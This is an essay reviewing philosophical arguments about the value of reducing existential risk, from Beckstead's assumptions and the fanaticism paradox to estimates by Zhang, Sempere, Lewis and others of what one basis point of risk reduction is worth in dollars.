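Additionality is the assumption that a period in which people exist, have good lives and live in a decent society is better than a period in which nothing of value happens. Someone who rejects it can still value a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk for the sake of people already alive, but can't count the value of later generations. On Bostrom's figures, the benefit to people already alive was equivalent to saving about 600,000 of them.

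Under Temporal Impartiality, the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs. Beckstead borrows an example from Parfit, in which somebody buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. Discounting at 5 per cent a year makes the earlier injury more than a hundred times as bad as the later one, though both children suffer the same harm. Even at 1 per cent a year, an endless future is worth only about as much as an undiscounted century, so reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth less than four days.

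Risk Neutrality makes the value of a gamble equal to its expected value, so a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is as good as saving ten for certain. The calculation relies on this assumption for a chance much smaller than one basis point. Reducing risk by a basis point gives one chance in 10,000 of preventing extinction, and if extinction is prevented, the chance of the 100-trillion-year future is only about one in 10,000. One chance in 100 million therefore accounts for 99.9 per cent of the expected value, and anyone who ignores chances that small must leave that value out.

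These assumptions are weaker than the total view. They do not imply what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Beckstead's assumptions allow, for instance, a theory on which a life improves the world only if its quality exceeds some threshold well above "barely worth living", as long as a future of good lives still counts for a great deal.

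### Trajectory changes and ordinary good works

Beckstead compares reducing existential risk with the immediate benefits of helping people. A dramatic worldwide success might make this century go twice as well, which adds one century's worth of value. Cutting existential risk by one in a million adds 10,000 years' worth, or a hundred times as much. He thinks humanity could manage such a cut because it has already reduced nuclear stockpiles, tracked asteroids and set up disease surveillance, and could do more of each. This is plausible for humanity as a whole, but a donor can't infer the cost from it. Matheny's $20 billion asteroid system would achieve half of the one-in-a-million cut.

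Like Bostrom, Beckstead also values faster economic and technological progress less than reducing existential risk. But this comparison leaves out what he calls ripple effects. Curing a child's blindness helps her parents, her school and her future employer, and the benefits spread from them to others. If good works speed up development, they may also change existential risk. Beckstead supposes a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers this century, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that this kills everyone. If getting through the century a year faster lowers the chance of war from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, it reduces extinction risk by 10⁻⁸. This indirect effect is worth 100 expected years, a hundred times the direct effect of one year's progress.

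Beckstead admits that somebody else might produce a similar calculation showing a loss of 100 years, since new technology can also be dangerous. But he thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out. This makes ripple effects important but doesn't show whether they are good or bad, so the comparison with ordinary charity remains open.

Beckstead infers that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He adds the qualification "other things being equal", but the costs are very different. American health programmes commonly pay about a thousand times as much for a year of life as the best global-health charities do. The ripple effects in rich countries would have to be about a thousand times as large to make up for the difference in cost, and Beckstead gives no evidence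 of a gap on that scale.

Beckstead concludes that we should focus on trajectory changes rather than on minimising existential risk. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how the future goes. Avoiding extinction is one example, and others might come from better values, political institutions or social norms. For example, the framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote still shapes government policy and is hard to alter. Bostrom's maxipok rule leaves out changes of this kind, but one that makes the whole future one millionth better is worth as much as cutting existential risk by one in a million, and it may be easier to achieve.

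In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi show that following Maxipok can lead to the worse option. Suppose that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If V is the value of the future without that government, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99V and accepting it 0.95V. Maxipok favours accepting it because it removes one percentage point of extinction risk, even though the permanent loss is equivalent to five.

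Bostrom suggests in the rule's defence that many good enough civilisations will approach the best possible course, leaving few futures between the very good and the very bad. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it. They are less sure about another defence, that the best uses of resources are so much better than all others that any future without them is nearly worthless by comparison. Even if that is true, their point about divided resources still applies.

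Beckstead and his successors are right that maxipok does not follow from the size of the future. Whether it is still good practical advice depends mainly on how long other changes last. A reform that makes life 5 per cent better for a thousand years adds the equivalent of 50 years, and it would have to last 20 million years to match a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk. Extinction is permanent, but MacAskill and Assadi argue that some values and institutions could also become fixed indefinitely this century, for example if advanced AI allowed a permanent world government. Beckstead is more cautious about finding such opportunities in advance. He observes that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, so the best approach may be as broad as improving education or science.

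### Do extra people, or extra centuries, count for less?

A person-affecting view challenges Additionality. The main theoretical argument for this view is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if the person had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. Beckstead replies that the argument also implies a conclusion almost nobody accepts. By the same reasoning, never existing can't be better for a child whose short life would contain nothing but pain, so creating that child would not make the world worse.

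Many defenders of the view therefore say that creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is neutral. Beckstead tests this against a case in which everyone freely decides not to have children, nobody is upset, and everyone alive is slightly better off. A strict person-affecting view implies that nothing has gone wrong even though humanity comes to an end, a conclusion Beckstead finds very hard to believe.

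The strongest intuition in favor of person-affecting views comes from a case in which a philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten extra children. If creating a happy person is as good as giving the same benefits to an existing one, paying the couples looks better, since the children get sight and everything else in a good life. Beckstead concedes that this conclusion is implausible and hard to avoid without a person-affecting view, but he thinks such views have more serious problems.

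That judgement relies on intuitions about extinction, but he argues in his second chapter that people's intuitions about the far future are especially unreliable. His fallback position is stronger. Even if extra people count for only 1 per cent as much as existing ones, a basis point is still worth a hundred centuries. The basis point would be worth only one century if their weight fell to one in 10,000.

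A different objection to Period Independence is that extra good centuries might count for less and less once there have been enough of them. One version puts an upper limit on their total value. Beckstead asks us to imagine that our descendants have flourished for 100 trillion years when they discover that they can go on for another 10⁸⁰ years. Either they have already reached the limit, and the extra years add essentially no value, or the limit is too high to affect any decision we are likely to face.

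A defender could say that the limit rises with humanity's potential, so the discovery raises it too. But suppose one civilisation lasts 100 trillion years, nearly as long as it could, while another lasts a billion years longer but passes up the extra 10⁸⁰ years. Strangely, the second would count as worse because it wasted most of its potential, although it had every good century that the first had and ten million more. Beckstead's objection seems right, but an upper limit would still protect against absurd gambles, which is its main attraction.

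### The devil at the deathbed

You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket that provides one more year of happy life with probability 0.9999. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that provides ten years with probability 0.9999², or about 0.9998. Your expected extra life would rise from about one year to almost ten, so the trade looks good. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.9999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.9999, so it multiplies the expected value by 9.999.

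Beckstead stops after 10,000 trades and gives the chance of winning as about one in 20,000. This is a slip, because 0.9999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.37. His figure fits a probability of 0.999 per trade, or about 100,000 trades at 0.9999. Either correction preserves the paradox he intended, in which a series of sensible trades replaces a nearly certain year of life with almost certain death.

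There are three ways to respond. You can accept every trade, which Beckstead calls reckless. You can refuse one of them, which he calls timid because it means giving up a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or you can deny that a series of improvements always ends with something better than you started with, which makes your preferences circular.

Recklessness leads to fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Take any number of years of life, n, and any tiny probability, p. A reckless person will give up n certain years for a chance p of living some much larger number of years, k. She would rather live for ever than for k years, so she must also prefer a chance p of living for ever to n certain years. If our descendants reasoned in the same way, they would have to spend nearly everything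 on looking for infinite value instead of building an excellent finite society, even if they were almost certain that infinite value was impossible.

An upper limit on value prevents this, but it produces extreme caution when things could go very well. Suppose that 10 trillion years of happy life is close to the limit. One coin toss offers 10 trillion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. A timid person has to choose the first, because the extra years add less value than the extra hour of misery takes away. If value also has a lower limit, she becomes reckless about terrible outcomes, and may accept an even chance that 10⁸⁰ people will suffer instead of 10 trillion in exchange for one person's extra day of enjoyment.

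Beckstead adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that, on standard assumptions about rational choice, even a person who is unsure which theory is correct will generally be fanatical if they give any credence to a fanatical theory without an upper limit.

"I have no solution to the paradox," Beckstead writes. He recommends using his four assumptions to compare finite outcomes, and supposing that whatever helps future generations to survive and flourish also gives them the best chance of achieving anything infinitely good. If finite and infinite considerations conflict, he would switch to a timid theory. He knows that this is inconsistent, but points out that physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade despite its contradictions. The comparison is limited because physicists could use experiments to find where Bohr's model failed, while Beckstead admits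 that moral philosophers have few such checks.

Beckstead returned to the problem with the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or circular, so the difficulty is not limited to people who care about the far future.

### If caution favours extinction

Risk Neutrality can also fail without an upper limit on value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, describes a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the gamble has the higher expected value, equivalent to 50 species rather than 49. Pettigrew thinks a cautious person may still choose the certain 49, and he adopts a theory by the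 philosopher Lara Buchak that lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes.

He applies this to a charity that works for a long and happy future. The charity might make the future long but fail to make it happy, so he supposes that for every three units of probability it adds to a long happy future, it adds one to a long miserable one, in which most people live in constant suffering.

Caution can reverse the verdict, as this example shows. Suppose the happy future is worth 100, the miserable one −100, and everything else, including early extinction, roughly zero. The happy and miserable futures each have a 1 per cent chance. A donation raises the probability of the happy future by 0.03 percentage points and that of the miserable one by 0.01 percentage points, so its expected value is (0.0003 × 100) − (0.0001 × 100) = +0.02.

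On Buchak's theory, the chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by some function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious chooser might square that chance. Before the donation, the value is

−100 + 100 × 0.99² + 100 × 0.01² = −1.98.

Afterwards it is

−100 + 100 × 0.9899² + 100 × 0.0103² ≈ −2.00.

By this method, the donation has made things worse, and a charity that worked for a painless end to humanity would make them better. Pettigrew argues that morality may require this kind of caution, because a choice that affects many people should reflect their attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the most risk-averse. He expects many readers to find the conclusion troubling and examines how they might resist it.

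The result is sensitive to the numbers. In this example, the donation becomes worthwhile again if the chance of the happy future is above about one in three. The result also depends on the charity making misery more likely. Work that made a long future less likely to be miserable would appeal most to a cautious chooser, and it counts as a trajectory change under Beckstead's definition.

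## From these arguments to charity comparisons and dollars per basis point

Around 2010, a small movement of donors, who later called themselves effective altruists, was ranking charities by how many lives they saved per dollar. Some of them had read Bostrom and wanted to include efforts to prevent extinction in the same ranking.

In *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*, Recumbent (2011) tried this with a spreadsheet on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Recumbent was the pen name of David Denkenberger, an engineer who had already concluded that fighting global poverty does about a hundred times as much good per dollar as fighting climate change. He had little direct evidence of what spending on existential risks would achieve, so he assumed that a dollar does more good when the expected damage is greater and less good when people already spend more on the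 problem. With at least 10³⁰ future minds at stake, AI, runaway nanotechnology, physics experiments gone wrong and very large asteroids ranked far ahead. Taken literally, his results meant that humanity should spend more than its whole economy on them, which he recognised as a problem. He still trusted the broad ranking, provided his errors were smaller than a factor of ten billion.

In this case the influence is documented. Denkenberger credited Bostrom, among others, with important recent work. He also told another member that he had read a paper on the cost-effectiveness of asteroid prevention, almost certainly Matheny's, and was trying to extend that kind of analysis.

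### Karnofsky and Kaas on estimates that look too good

GiveWell recommends charities that have strong evidence of helping people cheaply. A month before the spreadsheet appeared, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky objected to calculations of this kind in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Among other things, he criticizes the claim that charities working against extinction must be the best, because with so much at stake "any imaginable probability of success" is enough. He attributes the claim only to people GiveWell had met. It resembles Bostrom's argument, but the essay contains no evidence that these people got it from Bostrom.

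Karnofsky compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one, because three reviews are little evidence and few restaurants deserve 5 stars. He thinks donors should likewise combine each estimate of a charity with a prior, their earlier belief about such donations.

Suppose the prior is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates the value of a donation at X, with a standard error that is also X. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

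(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and one of 1,000 to 0.001. A larger estimate should therefore influence a donor less, provided its uncertainty grows in proportion to its size.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI, paid for a reply. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas (2013) argues that the objection depends mostly on assuming a bell curve. A bell curve makes a donation ten standard deviations above average about 10²² times less likely than an average one, so hardly any evidence could establish that such a donation exists. Such a prior would already have failed, since vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones.

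Kaas offers an alternative in which one charity in a thousand matches good international aid and one in a million is a hundred times better. Hardly any of those million charities are trying to do as much good as possible, so a donor can rule out most of them at once and has a better than one-in-a-million chance of finding the best one.

Kaas also compares costs. The asteroid search had cost about $100 million and, on his rough assumptions, removed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, or $10 billion per basis point. That is roughly $10,000 for each present life, ten times his figure for international aid, so the search is the better use of money only if humanity's whole future matters at least ten times as much as everyone now living. For AI, Kaas cites a talk by Anna Salamon, who estimated that a dollar of research saves eight present lives. That is less than $100,000 per basis point, so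 around $90 million would remove a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Kaas allows that this estimate, a good example of what Karnofsky was worried about, may be a few orders of magnitude too high.

Karnofsky responded that he had always agreed with the title of the reply. He was rejecting charities that rely on the size of the stakes and give no strong reason to think they can make a difference. Beckstead suggested that the prior should also cover ripple effects, in which case ordinary aid might not be many orders of magnitude less valuable. They then disagreed mainly about how much evidence a donor needs, and there was very little evidence about cost.

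### From the dissertation to grant-making

Beckstead, Singer and Wage put the case to general readers. Peter Singer's writing on poverty had inspired many of the donors, so his name mattered to them. The three ask how bad it would have been if the Toba supervolcano had wiped out humanity about 70,000 years ago, as some scientists think it nearly did. They argue that the deaths at the time would seem trivial beside the loss of the 100 billion people who have lived since. But they expressly leave open how much to spend on preventing extinction and how doing so ranks against helping the global poor. They knew of no systematic comparison of ways to reduce the risk.

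Beckstead is the clearest link between the philosophy and philanthropy. As a graduate student he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and he pledged half of his own to fighting poverty. In 2013, the year of his dissertation, a philanthropist asked him and the researcher Carl Shulman what they would do with unlimited funds. They answered in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* (Beckstead and Shulman, 2013) that they would begin by examining the long-run effects of a wide variety of options. In his posts and talks that year, Beckstead also considered whether it is better to strengthen humanity's general ability to meet future challenges than to work on particular ones.

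GiveWell was moving in a similar direction. *The moral value of the far future* (GiveWell, 2014) lists preventing catastrophes alongside economic development and better education or values as ways to help people not yet born. Donors who accept the importance of the far future therefore still have good reason to support GiveWell's top charities. Beckstead's *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015) explains the assumptions behind Open Philanthropy's new programme on pandemics, AI and other dangers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large funder that grew out of GiveWell. Beckstead later oversaw much of its grant-making on these risks.

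None of this told a grant-maker what to pay.

### Putting a price on 0.01 per cent

Bostrom measured reductions in existential risk in percentage points and millionths of a percentage point. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a reduction of 0.01 per cent, or one basis point, and estimates that it would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. The group was ultimately interested in AI but had no cost data for it, so it used asteroids and climate change as stand-ins.

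| Programme | Yearly cost | Fall in extinction risk, 2015–2100 | Yearly cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and deflecting asteroids | $250 million | 0.0043 basis points | $58.1 billion |
| Cutting carbon emissions | $1.2–3.1 trillion | 0.88 basis points | $1.3–3.5 trillion |
| Cooling the climate by geoengineering | $1–10 billion | 0.88 basis points | $1.1–11.4 billion |

The climate figures are very weak. AI Impacts starts from another organisation's rough guess that climate change has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing something close to extinction. It assumes that this chance falls in proportion to the chance of 6°C of warming, and that geoengineering would do as much good as cutting emissions. It also counts the whole cost of each programme as spending on extinction risk, although most of the benefits are of other kinds.

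Only the asteroid row uses one of Matheny's assumptions, that a defence system would work half the time. The spending continues every year until 2100, so the total for asteroids is about $5 trillion per basis point. Matheny's own figures give a similar cost of $4 trillion per basis point, based on $20 billion for 0.005 basis points.

In 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, asked on its main online forum how much donors should be willing to pay for one basis point. He took his estimates of the risks from Toby Ord, so any debt to Matheny is indirect at best. His own tentative answers were these:

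- At about $100 million per basis point, donors should fund a project if the estimate is a resilient one.
- At about $300 million he leaned towards funding urgent projects, but wanted more research on the others.
- At about $1 billion he leaned against funding a project in full, though research and seed money might be worthwhile.
- Far above $10 billion, he would not fund it.

Zhang inferred his estimate from one project that people in the movement had become willing to fund without much new evidence. He declined to name the project, and he had not measured what any project achieved. He adjusted the estimate for his own possible bias and for how much money might arrive later. A friend got a similar answer by dividing all the movement's funds by the remaining risk.

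In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the numbers were off the cuff and "very not robust", and that he worried about other people building on them. Another member did so, either before the warning or soon after. According to Sempere, in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, this member derived prices for a whole range of projects by working back from Zhang's numbers. When several estimates in this literature agree, it may be because they derive from the same earlier estimate.

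Matheny's system fails Zhang's tests by a wide margin. If a basis point is worth $1 billion, halving the asteroid risk is worth $5 million, and the system costs 4,000 times that. At $100 million per basis point, it costs 40,000 times what it is worth. Matheny's estimate of $2.50 per life-year still follows from his figures, because the system reduces risk at a cost of $4 trillion per basis point and each basis point saves 1.6 × 10¹² life-years. Paying $2.50 per life-year is excellent compared with American hospital care, but terrible if another project can save the same life-years for a fraction of a cent each.

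Whether any project really does so is much less certain than the asteroid figures, because the $1 billion figure rests on one person's judgement. A donor who took Karnofsky's advice would discount the cheap estimate more than the expensive one, but would have to discount it several thousandfold before asteroids became the better option.

### Against the best health charities

Suppose that only the 8 billion people now alive count. Reducing the risk of extinction by one basis point then saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If a good health charity saves a life for $5,000, doing the same amount of good through health would cost

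800,000 × $5,000 = $4 billion.

GiveWell's estimates of the cost per life saved by its best charities change from year to year. If reducing risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives, it is worth $2.4 billion at $3,000 per life and $5.6 billion at $7,000. At $5,000 per life, Bostrom's trillion lives per basis point would be worth $5 × 10¹⁵, about fifty times what the world produces in a year. Under Thorstad's constant-risk model, with risk at 20 per cent per century, the value falls to $2.5 billion.

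Open Philanthropy once used a figure of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion for each basis point (0.01%) of existential risk reduced. A basis point of the world's roughly 8 billion people is 800,000, so this comes to $25,000 per present life saved in expectation, about five times what it costs to save a life through health programs. At that price, someone who cares only about people now alive should prefer malaria nets. The figure came from research on faster responses to new diseases, and Open Philanthropy meant it to be conservative. It expected work on AI to be cheaper.

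The table converts some of these prices into the two units that donors most often compare.

| Price of one basis point | Cost per person now alive | Cost per life-year in Matheny's future |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (Zhang, fund) | $125 | 0.006 cents |
| $1 billion (Zhang, lean against) | $1,250 | 0.06 cents |
| $20 billion (Open Philanthropy) | $25,000 | 1.25 cents |
| $4 trillion (Matheny's system) | $5 million | $2.50 |

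One reply to Zhang worked backwards from a charity comparison to a cost per basis point. The commenter took someone else's expectation that a fund for long-term causes does 10 to 100 times as much good as GiveWell's charities, and a price of $4,250 per life. Multiplying that price by 800,000 lives and dividing by 10 or 100 gives $34 million to $340 million per basis point. He called this "a wrong method." It assumes that the fund beats health charities, so the result can't be evidence that it does. It also counts only lives saved in this century, although the original expectation may well have included future generations.

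Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* starts from *Astronomical Waste* and, as Bostrom also did there, counts only people already alive. Lewis puts the loss from extinction at 247 billion life-years. He assumes a risk of 1 per cent per century, spread evenly, and takes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie the idea that spending $1 billion a year might cut that risk by a hundredth. Each year's spending would then reduce the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a basis point, at about $4,000 per life-year saved. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he gets a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

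By Lewis's estimate, reducing extinction risk is more expensive than funding the best health charities but much cheaper than healthcare in rich countries. Preventing extinction therefore has value even on a person-affecting view, contrary to a common belief. However, the result depends almost entirely on how much $1 billion is assumed to reduce the risk. Lewis's inputs imply a price of $100 billion per basis point, a hundred times the level at which Zhang began to lean against funding.

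Even that price may be reasonable for a government. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies doing much more to prevent catastrophes, without any appeal to the far future. As a rough calculation, one basis point of extinction risk amounts to 34,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. The US road-safety agency values a life at $14.2 million, so removing that risk would be worth about $480 billion to the United States alone. Many programmes would also prevent disasters that kill millions without ending humanity, and this figure excludes that benefit. Matheny's system would still fail a cost-benefit test if preventing extinction were its only benefit and only American lives counted.

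Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, counted everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, but no later generations. It found that a project must reduce risk by at least 1.5 basis points per billion dollars (at most about $670 million per basis point) to do ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The projects it compared are hypothetical, and some, if they have any effect, have a 45 per cent chance of making things worse. Someone even slightly averse to doing harm would rank those projects below doing nothing. Campaigns to free hens from cages matched or beat nearly all the projects when the analysis used the organisation's own estimates of how much hens can feel.

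### What to pay, and what AI safety might cost

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, had answered Zhang with a figure of $70 billion or more, based on the value of the lives at stake. He later decided that this was the wrong calculation for a donor choosing among existential risks. He once worked out that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him in concentration and peace of mind, but it would be silly to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a basis point may be worth trillions, but a donor with a limited budget should still look for the cheapest one available.

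Sempere therefore proposes thresholds based on what money can buy. If spending the community's entire $3 billion to $15 billion eliminated a 7 to 30 per cent risk, each basis point would cost about $5.4 million, so he would enthusiastically support anything cheaper. For the upper threshold, he imagines paying 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 100 per cent to zero. That would cost roughly $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive as grossly inefficient. The upper threshold is less convincing as a rule for governments, because removing a small risk can be worth a price per basis point that nobody could afford for a large one.

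His estimate for AI is more useful to donors, since much of the money now goes to AI safety. He supposes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked on it for an average of three to seven years, at a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and that together they have lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. His resulting estimate is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

Within that range, the answer depends on how one averages. The median cost per basis point in Sempere's model is $27 million, but the mean is about $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the researchers achieve almost nothing and the cost per basis point becomes enormous. A donor with a million dollars to spend needs to know how much risk it would remove on average, which is 0.136 basis points in the model. That is equivalent to about $7 million per basis point, close to Sempere's threshold for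 enthusiastic support.

The headcounts and salaries are reasonably easy to check, but the reduction in risk, which matters most, is not. Sempere chose the lower limit because the effect was surely not negligible, and the upper one because 5 per cent seemed too high. SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned the work, suspected the true reduction was larger. Sempere also warns that the overall effect might be negative, since people worried about AI helped to found some of the companies now racing to build it.
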